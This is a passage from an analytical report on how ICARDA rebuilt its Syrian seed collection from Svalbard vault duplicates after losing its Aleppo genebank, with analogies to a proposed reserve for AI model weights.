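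ICARDA shipped seeds when security around Aleppo allowed, so it could not keep to the vault's normal opening dates. NordGen opened the vault specially for each shipment. One arrived on 21 November 2013, during the polar night, and Ola Westengen, then the vault's coordinator, helped receive it. In *Out of Syria* (2020), a participant recalls the contrast between the quiet of Svalbard and the war that the boxes had just left. The special openings were a small burden on NordGen, but the shipments needed them, because a store that accepted deposits only on fixed dates might have missed the few weeks when the roads were passable.

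The partners kept these deposits from the media until the last one was in the vault. On 22 April 2014 ICARDA's *Ensuring our future with diverse food supply* (2014) announced that more than 80 per cent of the collection now had a duplicate in Svalbard. The existence of a backup was already public, since Solh had told Nature Middle East in September 2012 that the genebank had copies in Svalbard and elsewhere. But ICARDA had held back the news that its staff were still moving seeds through a war zone. Publicity might have drawn attention to the drivers, and it would not have helped the seeds.

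The last shipment left Aleppo in January 2014, according to the joint account. ICARDA's April 2014 announcement says it left in February and arrived in March, but the two departure dates may refer to different stages of one journey. *Syrian seeds withdrawn from Arctic 'doomsday vault'*, an Associated Press report (Keyton, 2015), dates the last shipment to July 2012, which is too early because it leaves out the deliveries of 2013 and 2014. Resilience wrongly credits two wartime shipments with the whole total of more than 116,000 samples. Sending them took six years, mostly in peacetime.

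ICARDA had also spread duplicates among ordinary genebanks. CIMMYT, the international wheat and maize centre in Mexico, held more than 44,000 of ICARDA's accessions by the time of the CGIAR review. Others were at ICRISAT in India, with the United States Department of Agriculture, and in Germany, Turkey, Lebanon and Morocco. According to a fuller text of the April 2014 announcement, on a York University website, 98 per cent of accessions had a duplicate in another genebank outside Syria and the other 2 per cent were at ICARDA's relocation sites.

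By September 2015 ICARDA (2015) was claiming to have secured the entire collection abroad, but it later counted 1,657 accessions, a little over 1 per cent, as lost.

### Losing the use of the genebank, then the genebank

ICARDA lost Tel Hadya gradually, starting with the station's ability to supply seed. ICARDA normally sent out up to 25,000 samples a year, which required continual regeneration. This work became steadily harder from 2012 because shipping was slow, few specialists remained, and armed men controlled the land around the cold store.

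In September 2014 ICARDA settled its displaced scientists at two new bases, in Rabat, Morocco, and Terbol, Lebanon. The joint account reports that the last staff left the genebank that year, but several other sources, including Keyton and Syria Direct, place Syrian employees at the site in 2015. The joint account also reports that ICARDA's local staff lost access only after September 2015, so the staff who left in 2014 were probably the genebank's own specialists, while people from the surrounding villages continued to look after the building. Resilience dates the end of local access to October 2015 and attributes it to an order from ICARDA.

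ICARDA asked for its seeds back that September. In its press release of the 26th, it described the storage facilities in Aleppo as "still operational" and said it needed the seeds to answer requests from around the world. Solh added that staff had until recently been sending out seed from Aleppo. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow*, released the following month, says the cold store worked, but the immediate difficulty was that staff could not use the surrounding land to grow new stock. Norway's agriculture ministry gave the same explanation in a statement quoted by Common Dreams.

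Many news reports nevertheless implied that the war had already destroyed the genebank, and ICARDA publicly corrected them. On 7 October, after an incident involving warplanes the night before, ICARDA (2015) again contradicted reports, this time in online and Syrian media, and said the compound and genebank were safe. As far as anyone knew, the original seeds were still frozen and intact when the first boxes left Svalbard for Lebanon and Morocco that autumn.

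If the deposit agreement had kept the 2004 plan's condition that seeds could be released only when unavailable elsewhere, Norway could have refused ICARDA's request because the cold store in Aleppo still worked or because duplicates existed in Mexico. The rules for a reserve of AI models could easily create the same problem. If the host could release a model only after the original had been destroyed, the reserve would be useless to a ministry or court whose models were undamaged but in a data centre it could no longer enter.

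After September 2015, ICARDA could monitor the Aleppo site only from a distance. About a year later, its country director in Lebanon told Al Bawaba that staff could not enter the site and had heard only that it had more or less continuous electricity (*ICARDA relocates to Bekaa Valley to restore Aleppo seed bank*). *How We Saved Climate-Smart Seeds from the Conflict in Syria* (Solh, 2016) still described the base collection as being in Aleppo, though hard to reach.

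Remote monitoring ended in April 2017. As of 2020, the joint account could report only that at least two armed groups had occupied the premises and that long power cuts had probably damaged the seeds. According to the Italian Trade Agency, ICARDA learned only after the Assad government fell that the station had been looted and the original collection was gone.

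## How was the collection rebuilt in Lebanon and Morocco?

The packets that ICARDA took back from Svalbard held too few seeds to share with breeders, so it first had to grow each packet into a larger stock. It did this at two new sites with a mostly new staff, while still answering requests for seed. ICARDA regrew most of the wheat and barley within a few years, but some of the forage plants will probably take until 2030 or later.

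### Three withdrawals

ICARDA took back everything it had sent to Svalbard from Tel Hadya, in three stages.

| Year | Boxes | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total by ICARDA's count | Total by NordGen's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 128 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 | 38,073 |
| 2017 | 161 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 | 54,354 |
| 2019 | 36 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 | 24,057 |
| All | 325 | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 | 116,484 |

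The two counts differ by eight samples in all. NordGen's figure for 2019 is 24,064, but that includes seven rye samples belonging to the Swiss genebank Agroscope. Neither organisation explains the remaining difference, which is probably clerical. NordGen counts entries in its catalogue, which do not always match the contents of the boxes. Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017) gives 52,451 samples for the second withdrawal, about 1,900 fewer than either later count. That figure was probably provisional, because the announcement came out within days of the withdrawal.

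At the end of 2025, ICARDA was still the only depositor that had used the vault to replace a collection it could no longer reach. Two other depositors had made small routine withdrawals, NordGen in 2014 and Agroscope in 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) nevertheless calls ICARDA the only genebank that had needed to withdraw seeds so far, and New Lines Magazine makes a similar claim.

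Spreading the withdrawals over four years made sense, because ICARDA could sow only part of the collection each season and the remaining packets were safer in Svalbard than in a borrowed cold room. The first batch contained cereals, legumes and forage crops. The last was mainly wheat and barley for Morocco, with five boxes of clover, pea and other forage plants for Lebanon.

Each withdrawal also removed a backup from the Svalbard vault and exposed those seeds to the ordinary risks of transport and farming. CGIAR's *ICARDA Genebank Review 2019* (2019) warned that in some cases ICARDA was regenerating its only safety duplicates. A reserve of AI models would not lose its backup in a withdrawal, because the host could copy a model's files for the depositor and keep the stored set.

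### Terbol and Rabat

ICARDA divided the collection by crop. It put cultivated wheat, barley, lentil and chickpea in Rabat, where most of its breeders now worked. Terbol received faba bean, grasspea, forage plants and the wild relatives of cereals and legumes.

The wild relatives were an important reason for having two sites. According to CGIAR's 2016 review of the genebank, people in Morocco considered some of ICARDA's species invasive, so growing them in open fields there could have created a weed problem. There was no such objection in Lebanon, which lies in the Fertile Crescent, where many of these plants already grow wild. Terbol was also close enough to Syria for ICARDA to keep using its specialists from Aleppo.

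According to ICARDA, it already owned the station at Terbol in Lebanon and had signed a formal agreement with Morocco in January 1985. A ministry or company restarting an AI model abroad would also save time if it had already agreed terms with a host government and a data centre.

Two genebanks cost more to run than one, but each can store duplicates for the other, an arrangement that CGIAR's 2019 reviewers endorsed.

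The seeds reached Lebanon before the new genebank was ready. The American University of Beirut lent ICARDA a building with cold storage a few kilometres from Terbol, where ICARDA stored about 8,600 packets from the first withdrawal. Mariana Yazbek, who manages the Terbol genebank, told New Lines Magazine that the scientists there "became architects, engineers, and interior designers". ICARDA (2016) reports that the new building opened on 29 September 2016, a year after the first withdrawal. It has room for 70,000 accessions and runs on generators during the daily power cuts.

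The work in Rabat took much longer. Morocco's National Institute for Agricultural Research (INRA) hosted the genebank on its campus. In November 2016 the cold rooms there could hold 45,000 accessions in the active collection and 50,000 in the base collection. CGIAR's reviewers calculated that the rooms would be too small within two years and called for immediate action. INRA set aside land in October 2017, and ICARDA planned to build in 2018. By mid-2019 ICARDA expected to open the building in February 2020, but later that year it pushed the date back to the end of 2020. According to CGIAR's *SEEDS FOR LIFE* (2022), the building opened on 18 May 2022, more than six years after the first seeds had arrived.

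The new cold rooms in Rabat are large enough for ICARDA's entire collection, according to *Gene bank strengthens global agricultural efforts in a changing climate* (2022), an article from ACIAR, the Australian government's agricultural research agency. Before the rooms were ready, staff worked in what the 2019 reviewers described as very constrained conditions. They could still grow seed during the delay because the fields and laboratories were already available.

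Ahmed Amri, ICARDA's head of genetic resources, started the work in Lebanon with experienced people from Syria and hired young curators and assistants in Lebanon and Morocco. One of the Syrians was Ali Shehadeh, who had found diesel for the cold rooms at Tel Hadya and then helped run the work at Terbol. In September 2017 Shehadeh went to Svalbard to collect the second batch of seeds.

In a profile of its genebank for CGIAR (2020), ICARDA reported that it had recruited and trained two complete teams, 15 people in all, within five years. The older staff made a deliberate effort to pass on what they knew. ICARDA worried about losing the new recruits, who were young and wanted chances to develop that it might not be able to offer.

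### From one packet to a new stock

Crop Trust's *Genebank essential operations* (2020) describes the usual steps of regeneration, which a packet of wheat from the first withdrawal can illustrate. The packet left Svalbard in September 2015, and ICARDA's staff sowed its seeds by hand that November. In Morocco they used 11 hectares at Marchouch, a research station 68 kilometres south of Rabat. When CGIAR's reviewers suggested machines, ICARDA replied that it had been exploring mechanical harvesting and threshing but still had problems with seeds getting mixed. A few grains left in a machine can contaminate the next accession.

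Wheat is one of the easiest crops to regenerate because its flowers mostly fertilise themselves. Staff can sow thousands of accessions in adjacent plots with little risk of cross-pollination. But the first season at Marchouch was dry, and ICARDA saved most of the plots only by finding extra water for irrigation.

While the plants grow, staff record traits such as height and flowering time. Breeders use these records to choose accessions, and staff can use them to detect packets that contained the wrong plant. After the harvest in early summer, workers thresh and clean each accession separately. Al Bawaba reports that in Lebanon, dozens of young women, mostly from nearby villages, sifted the first harvest by hand in the borrowed university building.

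A laboratory then checks the seed for diseases, because other countries may refuse infected material. Staff also germinate a sample to measure how much of the new harvest is alive, which gives them a baseline for later tests.

ICARDA harvested more seed than it could test, and in 2019 CGIAR's reviewers found a backlog of accessions that had gone into storage without an initial germination test. They told ICARDA to test every accession, using one sample of seeds instead of the usual two until it had caught up. ICARDA made the change within weeks, though the backlog remained. The completed tests gave good results, with many accessions germinating at 100 per cent.

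Next, staff dry, weigh, count and seal the seed. A mistake in drying or sealing may stay hidden for years, until someone opens the packet and the seeds fail to sprout. If the harvest is large enough, it supplies the active and base collections, a duplicate for another genebank and a new duplicate for Svalbard. If it is too small, staff sow some of it again the following season.

The quickest accessions were withdrawn, regrown and returned to the vault in 17 months. *Seeds from Aleppo back in the Seed Vault*, a news item from the vault, reports that ICARDA returned its first new seeds, harvested in summer 2016, on 22 February 2017.

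### Plants that need cages and bees

Faba bean is more difficult because insects carry its pollen between plants and would cross accessions grown side by side. Staff therefore grow faba bean and grasspea in 40 isolation cages at Terbol. Both species can set seed with their own pollen, so the cages only have to keep out insects that might bring pollen from elsewhere.

Many forage plants cannot fertilise themselves and need a pollinator to bring pollen from another plant of the same accession. ICARDA grows these species in another 200 cages with bumblebees inside. In 2016, when it had difficulty importing bees from the Netherlands, staff began to try local pollinators. If each of these cages holds one accession, ICARDA can grow about 200 of them at a time, compared with thousands of wheat accessions.

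Wild species bring further problems. Many produce few seeds, and some scatter them as soon as they ripen, so staff have to collect them in time. The seeds of others stay dormant until they get the right treatment. In 2016 ICARDA's collection included 718 species and subspecies. More than 130 of these cross-pollinated, and more than 100 were perennials, which may not flower in their first year. At one point Yazbek's team was growing almost 30 species of wild relatives next to one another.

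Small sowings can lose variation by chance, which geneticists call drift. Regeneration can also favour plants that suit the new site, and staff can mix up labels. The Crop Trust therefore advises genebanks to regenerate as little as possible. ICARDA had to regenerate nearly its whole collection at once, on unfamiliar land and with new staff.

CGIAR's 2019 reviewers thought ICARDA had rebuilt the collection well. They praised its careful handling of many species at once and found the fields in Lebanon well organised, but they did not see the fields in Morocco, where ICARDA grew most of the accessions. They also criticised ICARDA's record-keeping. The old database from Aleppo was still running offline because staff relied on its functions, and the new online system was incomplete. Neither held enough detail about work in the fields. In its response to the review, the Crop Trust wrote that data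 management had "plagued ICARDA for some time".

Model weights do not drift when a computer copies them, but a new team that received the files without clear notes on which version they were or how to run them could lose much of the time that exact copying saved.

### How long the rebuilding takes

From 2016 ICARDA regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year on average. The Crop Trust reports that all of CGIAR's genebanks together, including ICARDA's, grew about 56,000 accessions a year between 2012 and 2019. ICARDA was sowing the equivalent of a fifth of its collection every year, while a typical CGIAR genebank sows each accession about once every 12 or 13 years. The Crop Trust notes that this pace was possible only because so many of the accessions were self-pollinating crops such as wheat, barley, lentil and chickpea.

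By the end of the 2019 season, 83,702 accessions were available to anyone who requested them. That was a little under 60 per cent of the collection, against CGIAR's target of 90 per cent for all its genebanks. It was also fewer than the 120,000 expected from four harvests of 30,000, probably because ICARDA had to sow some accessions more than once and had not finished testing others. ICARDA also reported that 107,000 accessions had been "regenerated and conserved", which presumably includes seed not yet ready to send out.

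ICARDA wrote in the same profile that it had started five years earlier with "ZERO" accessions regenerated and available. This is a slight exaggeration, since its workplan shows about 5,000 cereal and legume accessions in the active collection in Rabat in 2015. ICARDA had also acquired 15,759 new accessions since 2012, which needed regenerating along with the seeds from Svalbard.

The planned end date varied by crop in the workplan that CGIAR published with its 2016 review. ICARDA planned to sow about 12,000 packets of cultivated wheat and barley from Svalbard each year and have that whole collection back in store by 2022. It planned to finish lentil and chickpea the same year, at 4,300 packets annually, and faba bean and grasspea in 2025, at about 1,000 a year.

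The forage collection was the slowest to rebuild. ICARDA planned to sow 1,500 packets of forage seed a year starting in 2018, and to sow the last of the packets from Svalbard in 2028. Even if everything went well, only about 70 per cent of the forage accessions would be in the active collection by 2030.

ICARDA kept roughly to this schedule at first. The plan called for about 77,000 accessions in the active collections by the end of 2019, excluding wild cereals, and somewhat more were available. New Lines Magazine reports that ICARDA expected to need several more growing cycles, lasting until 2030 or longer if funding fell short.

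The same article says that by 2020 ICARDA had regenerated all of the more than 140,000 accessions it had retrieved from the vault. That cannot be right, because only 116,476 samples came from the vault and ICARDA was still working through the remainder that September. A later ICARDA poster says that it restored the collection and made it available in less than ten years. This is plausible for the main food crops, but hard to reconcile with the plan for forages unless ICARDA sped that work up considerably.

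A breeder might thus have waited a year or two for a particular accession of ordinary wheat, but more than a decade for a clover species that was difficult to regenerate. The vault had preserved both equally well. The waits differed because of the plants' biology and the number of cages at Terbol.

### What it cost

Moving the seeds was cheap. The Crop Trust spent a little over 75,000 US dollars preparing and shipping about 115,000 of ICARDA's seed samples in 2015 and 2017, or roughly 65 cents a sample. This covered both withdrawals and the first new duplicates that ICARDA sent back.

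Nobody appears to have published a total for the rest of the rebuilding, but the available figures are much larger. ICARDA reports that it spent more than 3 million dollars setting up over 400 square metres of laboratories and 160 hectares of research fields in Rabat. That figure covers facilities for ICARDA's whole research programme in Morocco, not just the genebank, and excludes the cost of the building at Terbol.

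The cost of regeneration itself can only be estimated. CGIAR put the yearly cost of ICARDA's genebank at about 1.3 million dollars in 2011, before the war drove it out of Syria. According to Crop Trust's *Efficient Management of International Crop Collections* (2015), regeneration is a seed genebank's most expensive activity and, together with recording the plants' characteristics, takes about a fifth of running costs. For ICARDA, the two together would cost about 260,000 dollars in a normal year.

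If ICARDA normally regenerated about 8 per cent of its collection a year, the average for CGIAR, each accession would have cost around 23 dollars. At that price, 30,000 accessions would cost about 700,000 dollars a year, or nine times the freight bill for 2015 and 2017 combined. The true figure could be well above or below this, because wheat costs less than average to grow, caged clover costs far more, and prices have risen since 2011. An older study, *Cost of conserving genetic resources at ex Situ genebanks*, calculated that an endowment of about 12.5 million dollars, earning 4 per cent a year after inflation, could support the Aleppo genebank permanently. That implies a lower annual budget of about 500,000 dollars. Even on that basis, a year of regeneration at ICARDA's pace would have cost several times as much as the shipping.

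Amri told New Lines Magazine that funding was the biggest challenge of the move. The money came from CGIAR's joint programme for its genebanks, the European Union, the German development agency GIZ and the Crop Trust, while Morocco supported the new building in Rabat. The *2017 Genebank Platform annual plan of work and budget* shows 31.6 million dollars for all 11 CGIAR genebanks that year, so ICARDA was competing with ten others for its largest regular source of funding. In 2019 the Crop Trust saw signs that ICARDA still lacked money for some basic operations. ICARDA was hiring consultants for germination tests because it could not afford permanent staff.

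ICARDA raised most of this money after it lost the use of Tel Hadya. It could do so because donors had known it for decades and it kept its international legal status when it moved. A court or elected government that had just lost power might find it much harder to raise money, particularly if other states were unsure whether to recognise it. Anyone setting up a reserve of AI models for such a case would therefore have to provide in advance for computing power and skilled staff, which are likely to cost far more than sending the files.

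### New duplicates for Svalbard and seeds for breeders

ICARDA began depositing new seeds in the vault long before it made its last withdrawal. It sent the first 15,160 samples in February 2017 and another 7,511 that September. *ICARDA seeds in and out on the same day*, a news item from the vault, reports that the September seeds went in as the second withdrawal came out.

By August 2019 the total had reached 42,729. A shipment of 28,500 samples that October, about two-thirds of them from Morocco, raised the total to 71,229. By September 2020 it was just over 81,000.

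That is about 70 per cent of the number ICARDA had withdrawn, but some of the new samples came from other sources, so ICARDA had replaced a smaller share of the original deposit. It had also started sending duplicates to other genebanks again, and they held about 35,000 by 2020. Until ICARDA finished duplicating the collection, part of it had fewer copies than before the war.

The deposits continued at a slower pace. NordGen recorded 2,707 samples from ICARDA in June 2025. They were listed under Lebanon, the site with most of the difficult species.

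ICARDA had meanwhile become a major supplier again. According to CGIAR, it sent 5,312 samples to users outside CGIAR in 2020, about a sixth of what CGIAR's 11 genebanks sent to such users that year. Only ICRISAT and CIMMYT sent more. ICARDA had sent out 25,000 samples in its best years at Tel Hadya, but that figure probably included seeds for CGIAR's own breeders, and the pandemic disrupted work at genebanks in 2020.

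## How much was lost, and how much of the rescue was due to the vault?

ICARDA lost the entire original collection at Tel Hadya, but copies of almost every accession existed elsewhere. By its own count, only 1,657 of 141,052 accessions are missing. The Svalbard vault supplied most of the replacements. However, other genebanks held many of the same seeds, so the vault probably helped mainly by making the recovery faster and more complete.

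### Counting the accessions

By 2014, Svalbard held duplicates of 116,476 of the accessions in Syria, and Turkey held duplicates of another 13,939. The other 10,637, about 7.5 per cent of the collection, depended on copies elsewhere. Some of these copies were in ordinary genebanks such as CIMMYT's in Mexico, and others may have been among the packets that staff drove to Lebanon.

The final loss was much smaller than 10,637. Zakaria Kehel, the head of ICARDA's genetic resources team, put it at fewer than 2,000 samples, according to a Syrian state news agency report relayed by the Italian Trade Agency (ITA, 2026) in March 2026. That fits ICARDA's more exact figure of 1,657. If all the losses were among the 10,637, about 84 per cent of that group survived without help from Svalbard or the Turkish deposit.

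ICARDA's inventories show larger gaps in some crops.

| Crop group | Accessions in Syria, June 2012 | Accessions in Lebanon and Morocco, April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea | 6,106 | 4,180 | −1,926 |
| Chickpea | 14,214 | 13,222 | −992 |
| Faba bean | 9,542 | 8,745 | −797 |
| Medick (a clover-like forage plant) | 8,413 | 7,628 | −785 |
| Vetch | 6,147 | 5,736 | −411 |
| Range and pasture plants | 5,860 | 5,773 | −87 |
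| Lentil | 10,496 | 13,467 | +2,971 |
| Barley | 28,321 | 30,060 | +1,739 |
| All other groups | 51,953 | 56,096 | +4,143 |
| Whole collection | 141,052 | 144,907 | +3,855 |

Six groups had shrunk by a total of 4,998 accessions, three times the loss ICARDA reports. The whole collection grew only because ICARDA had acquired 15,759 new accessions since 2012. If the 2020 inventory includes all of those, it contains about 129,000 of the original accessions, nearly 12,000 fewer than Tel Hadya had held.

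Most of that gap was probably temporary. It is close in size to the 10,637 accessions that were in neither Svalbard nor Turkey, which suggests that ICARDA had not yet brought many of them back from other genebanks. ICARDA could reasonably regard an accession as safe while CIMMYT or another institution still had it. Curators may also have merged some duplicate accessions. The number of pea accessions fell by almost a third, but peas are not one of ICARDA's main crops and may have been a low priority.

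ICARDA's chickpea collection has since recovered, at least in number. Genesys' *Genebank details*, an undated page from an online catalogue of genebank holdings, lists about 152,000 accessions at ICARDA, including 15,385 of chickpea. That is more chickpea accessions than ICARDA had in Syria, even when the Syrian count includes wild relatives. But some may be new acquisitions, which would not replace a lost landrace.

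The figure of 1,657 also gives every accession equal weight, whatever its value. More than half of ICARDA's collection consists of landraces and wild relatives, and the rest includes breeding lines and released varieties. Losing a landrace that farmers no longer grow would matter much more than losing a commercial variety that many seed companies still sell.

### What else the war destroyed

The armed group controlling Tel Hadya banned ICARDA's staff from the station in October 2015, according to an ICARDA speaker in Al Jazeera's *Life After Conflict* (2019). According to Resilience, ICARDA itself ordered staff to stay away, possibly because of the ban.

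By the time the Assad government fell in December 2024, the station's laboratories were unusable as well. It is unclear whether someone emptied the cold rooms or the seeds died when the power failed. Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025) includes a June 2025 photograph of ICARDA's damaged logo at the station.

Much of the equipment had disappeared years earlier. The Crop Trust's record of a 2014 and 2015 grant, *Upgrading of genebank facilities and capacity and reconstitution of ICARDA's collections*, refers to the looting of most of the headquarters' equipment and facilities. The grant helped pay for the move and for new field and laboratory equipment. ICARDA's country director in Lebanon told Al Bawaba that ICARDA had got about 100 of its 300 vehicles out. ICARDA also moved its main herbarium, a reference collection of dried forage plants, to Lebanon.

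ICARDA could not move its long-term field trials in the same way. Such a trial measures the same plots year after year, so a team that starts again on different soil loses the comparison with earlier years, even if it has kept all the data. Breeders also lost time because they postponed crosses when seed was unavailable, and a count of surviving accessions leaves out those delays. Most of the seed ICARDA sent out went to the United States, according to Ahmed Amri in Scientific American's *Syrian Seed Bank Gets New Home Away from War*.

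Syrian farmers lost seeds as well. Fighting displaced thousands of them, and armed groups looted their farms. Syria Direct reports that some families lost varieties they had grown for generations, while others carried seeds abroad. Longo Maï, a network of European farming cooperatives, retrieved Syrian seeds from refugees and from national seed banks in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and grew them to produce more. Some of the seeds went to Buzuruna Juzuruna, a farm in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley with a library of more than 1,000 seed types. Plants descended from those seeds are growing in Syria again.

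These farmers recovered some local varieties without using the Svalbard vault, which does not accept deposits from individuals. Their effort was far smaller than ICARDA's. No one knows how many varieties disappeared, because no one had listed them beforehand.

### ICARDA returns to Syria

ICARDA resumed work in Syria in 2025. That October it met in Damascus with the agriculture ministry and 85 senior representatives to plan the recovery of Syrian farming. According to AgroSpectrum's *ICARDA and Syrian institutions unite to strengthen food security*, the minister, Amjad Badr, promised to support ICARDA's full return, and ICARDA's director general, Aly Abousabaa, said it was important to re-establish the research centre at Tel Hadya.

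The work so far has mainly aimed to get good seed to farmers. Seed Today's *Restoring Syria's Seed Systems* reports that a project funded by Britain and FAO bought 1,625 kilograms of early-generation seed of Syrian varieties in late 2025. That seed is now being multiplied on seven plots at research stations, and 49 farmers are growing certified wheat seed on nearly 200 hectares. The partners expect hundreds of tonnes of seed by 2027.

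ICARDA has also opened a laboratory in Aleppo that tests seeds for pests and diseases. Syrian specialists on a training course visited the laboratory and the Tel Hadya station, where they saw seed multiplication and variety trials, according to Food Online's *Rebuilding Agricultural Capacity In Syria Through Science And Partnership* (2026). So at least part of the station is working again.

ITA describes the work as the rehabilitation of ICARDA's genebank in Aleppo. But most of the activities it lists, such as exchanging plant material and training staff, involve Syria's national genebank. The rebuilt international collection remains in Lebanon and Morocco. ICARDA would also have to find money for a larger return to Syria while its regular funding is falling. Its *Financial Statements* show that income from CGIAR's pooled funds fell by 27 per cent in 2025, to 10.2 million dollars.

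### Could ICARDA have rebuilt without Svalbard?

Mariana Yazbek, who manages the Terbol genebank, told Al Bawaba that in 2015 ICARDA could replace its seed either by collecting older duplicates from seven or eight other genebanks, where some of the material was 20 to 30 years old, or by going to Svalbard, "because everything is there". About a sixth of the collection in fact had no copy in the vault, but no other site held nearly as much of it.

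The joint account gives similar reasons for the choice. Svalbard had the most accessions and the freshest seed. The older duplicates varied in age, and ICARDA had divided them by crop among institutions with which it had different legal agreements. To use them, ICARDA's staff would have had to match several sets of records and arrange separate shipments, each with its own import papers.

Seeds are less likely to sprout as they age, so an old packet may need an extra season or two to produce a large enough stock. But many 20- or 30-year-old seeds would still have grown. Some of ICARDA's samples had already been in storage for 30 years and could last much longer with careful monitoring. An older duplicate may even be closer to what the collector gathered, if it has been regenerated fewer times.

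Without Svalbard, ICARDA could still have started sowing cereals from CIMMYT, in Mexico, while it negotiated with other genebanks for the rest. CIMMYT alone held more than 44,000 of ICARDA's accessions, and ICARDA could regenerate only about 30,000 samples a year. In February 2016, scientists in Mexico and Morocco were already restoring more than 30,000 wheat accessions from the Syrian genebank and studying their genes, according to *Global science team rescues rare wheat seed from the Fertile Crescent* (Lutz, 2016).

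The main cereals might therefore have been delayed by one or two years, though this is only a guess. Forage plants and wild relatives would probably have been delayed longer, because a poor first sowing could have set them back by several years.

It is harder to estimate how many accessions would have disappeared altogether without the vault. In 2014 ICARDA announced that 98 per cent of the collection was duplicated in other genebanks outside Syria. That figure probably included Svalbard, because the Svalbard and Turkish duplicates alone covered more than 92 per cent. If it excluded Svalbard, almost nothing depended on the vault alone.

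The 10,637 accessions in neither place are a rough test of how well the other copies would have worked without the vault. If about 16 per cent of them were lost, the same rate among the 116,476 accessions in Svalbard would have meant losing another 18,000, raising the total loss from 1 per cent of the collection to about 14 per cent.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 10,637 may have survived only because staff drove them to Lebanon, in which case the older duplicates were less reliable than the calculation assumes. But the vault's rules require a duplicate in another genebank, so the accessions in Svalbard should have been better covered than average. The vault may have saved anywhere from almost none to 20,000 or more accessions that would otherwise have disappeared.

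A country can recover seeds from an ordinary genebank even a century after they were collected. In November 2026 Syria's agricultural research authority announced that it had recovered 231 bread wheat accessions with the help of the John Innes Centre, a British plant science institute. *Siria recupera semillas de trigo de hace un siglo* (Alawi, 2026) reports that they come from a collection that Arthur Watkins, a Cambridge researcher, assembled in the 1920s from 32 countries. Only five are of Syrian origin, and the rest come from elsewhere in the Middle East and the Mediterranean. They are useful to Syrian breeders, but Watkins did not choose them to duplicate a Syrian collection, so they cannot replace a systematic copy of one.

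The vault also changed what ICARDA copied. ICARDA had been sending duplicates to other genebanks since 1985, one crop at a time. Yazbek says that when Svalbard opened, ICARDA decided to send another complete copy there. Perhaps it could have arranged to store a complete copy at a large genebank in Germany or the United States, but it had not done so in more than twenty years. The vault offered free storage under a single contract for every crop, which made a complete copy much easier to organise.

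The value of a reserve for an AI model would depend heavily on who else had the weights. If the developer had published them, thousands of people might have copies, and the reserve would mainly add good records and a known location. If they were secret, there would be no outside institution like CIMMYT to ask for copies, and the reserve might be the only source beyond the developer's data centres. It would then deserve more of the credit for any recovery than Svalbard does for ICARDA's.

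### Staff, host countries and money

The rescue also depended on things other than the vault, most clearly the drive to Turkey. If staff had left those 13,939 accessions at Tel Hadya, ICARDA would have lost more than nine times as many accessions as it did. By this estimate, the few people who trucked them out saved nearly as many accessions from disappearing as the vault did.

After the war began, staff in Syria got 28,302 accessions out, a fifth of the collection, including those they shipped to Svalbard. The other duplicates in Svalbard had left Syria in peacetime and would have survived even if everyone had fled in 2011. But ICARDA would still have needed experienced people from Aleppo to train its new teams.

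ICARDA also needed host countries. If Lebanon or Morocco had refused, it might have found another host, because it had staff and contacts in several other countries, including Tunisia and Jordan. But it would have struggled to replace Terbol, which already had a station and suited wild relatives.

Donors kept paying partly because of ICARDA's legal position. According to its *Financial Statements*, ICARDA is an autonomous international organisation with its own board of trustees. Its founders were the World Bank's main lending arm, FAO, the United Nations Development Programme and Canada's International Development Research Centre. According to the joint account, recognition from FAO's bodies allowed ICARDA to continue as an international genebank after it moved, and ICARDA's status and long partnerships gave donors and host countries confidence.

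A national genebank would have been in a weaker position than ICARDA. Herbold and Engels (*Genebanks at Risk*, 2023) studied 80 important genebanks holding about 65 per cent of the world's stored accessions. They found that money was a major problem for national genebanks in developing countries, while the Crop Trust had given the international ones considerable financial security. A poor country's genebank might recover a complete set of seeds from Svalbard but be unable to pay to grow them.

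An AI company or government ministry would be more like a national genebank than like ICARDA. A faction that captured the state could change the law the organisation exists under, replace its managers or freeze its accounts. International legal status would be slow to arrange and hard to obtain during a crisis.

The recovery needed seeds, people, land and money all at once, so dividing the credit into percentages would be a mistake. A better approach is to ask how easily ICARDA could have replaced each of them. Other genebanks could have provided much of what the vault did, though more slowly and with some accessions lost. But ICARDA had no possible substitute for having copies outside Syria before the cold store failed.

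### How much one success can prove

ICARDA's withdrawals showed that Norway would return boxes on request and that the packets held enough living seed to start new stocks. Some of those packets may have spent 11 years in the vault.

One depositor's experience is very weak evidence of how often such rescues work. The first could have succeeded even if such rescues normally succeed only one time in twenty. Counting three withdrawals doesn't help much, because they had the same depositor, host and staff. The better reason to expect future rescues to work is that people understand each step, from cold storage to sowing, and genebanks carry out most of them routinely.

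Conditions were also favourable. Norway was at peace and on good terms with the depositor. No one disputed who was entitled to act for ICARDA, and no other genebank was trying to rebuild a large collection from the vault at the same time. A withdrawal from a reserve of AI models might begin with two groups claiming to be the depositor, a problem Norway has never faced at Svalbard.

ICARDA also had about four and a half years between the start of the war and the loss of access to the station, and the cold store kept working throughout. Plotters inside an AI company might need only hours to delete its models or lock others out of them.

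The vault's records don't include the worst failures, because a genebank that loses its collection without having sent anything to Svalbard has nothing to withdraw.

### Other damaged genebanks

Iraq's genebank is one of those missing cases. Looters attacked it after the American-led invasion of 2003, five years before the Svalbard vault opened, and Syria Direct reports that thousands of traditional varieties were lost. Afghanistan also lost its entire genebank. ICARDA and Iraq both faced war and looting, but ICARDA had sent most of its collection abroad before the fighting began.

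Floods and fires have destroyed seeds in peacetime. Herbold and Engels report that a flood at Thailand's national genebank in 2011 destroyed some of its 20,000 unique rice accessions. The vault was already open, but it could not replace samples that no one had duplicated.

The 2006 typhoon flood and the 2012 fire at the Philippine national genebank were more than bad luck. Herbold and Engels used a reinsurance company's software to score the natural hazards at each of their 80 sites from 0 to 300. The Philippine genebank scored highest, at 152, compared with an average of about 32 and a score of 9 for Svalbard. The score covers storms, floods and earthquakes but not fires, and it measures a location's exposure, not how well a building would withstand the event.

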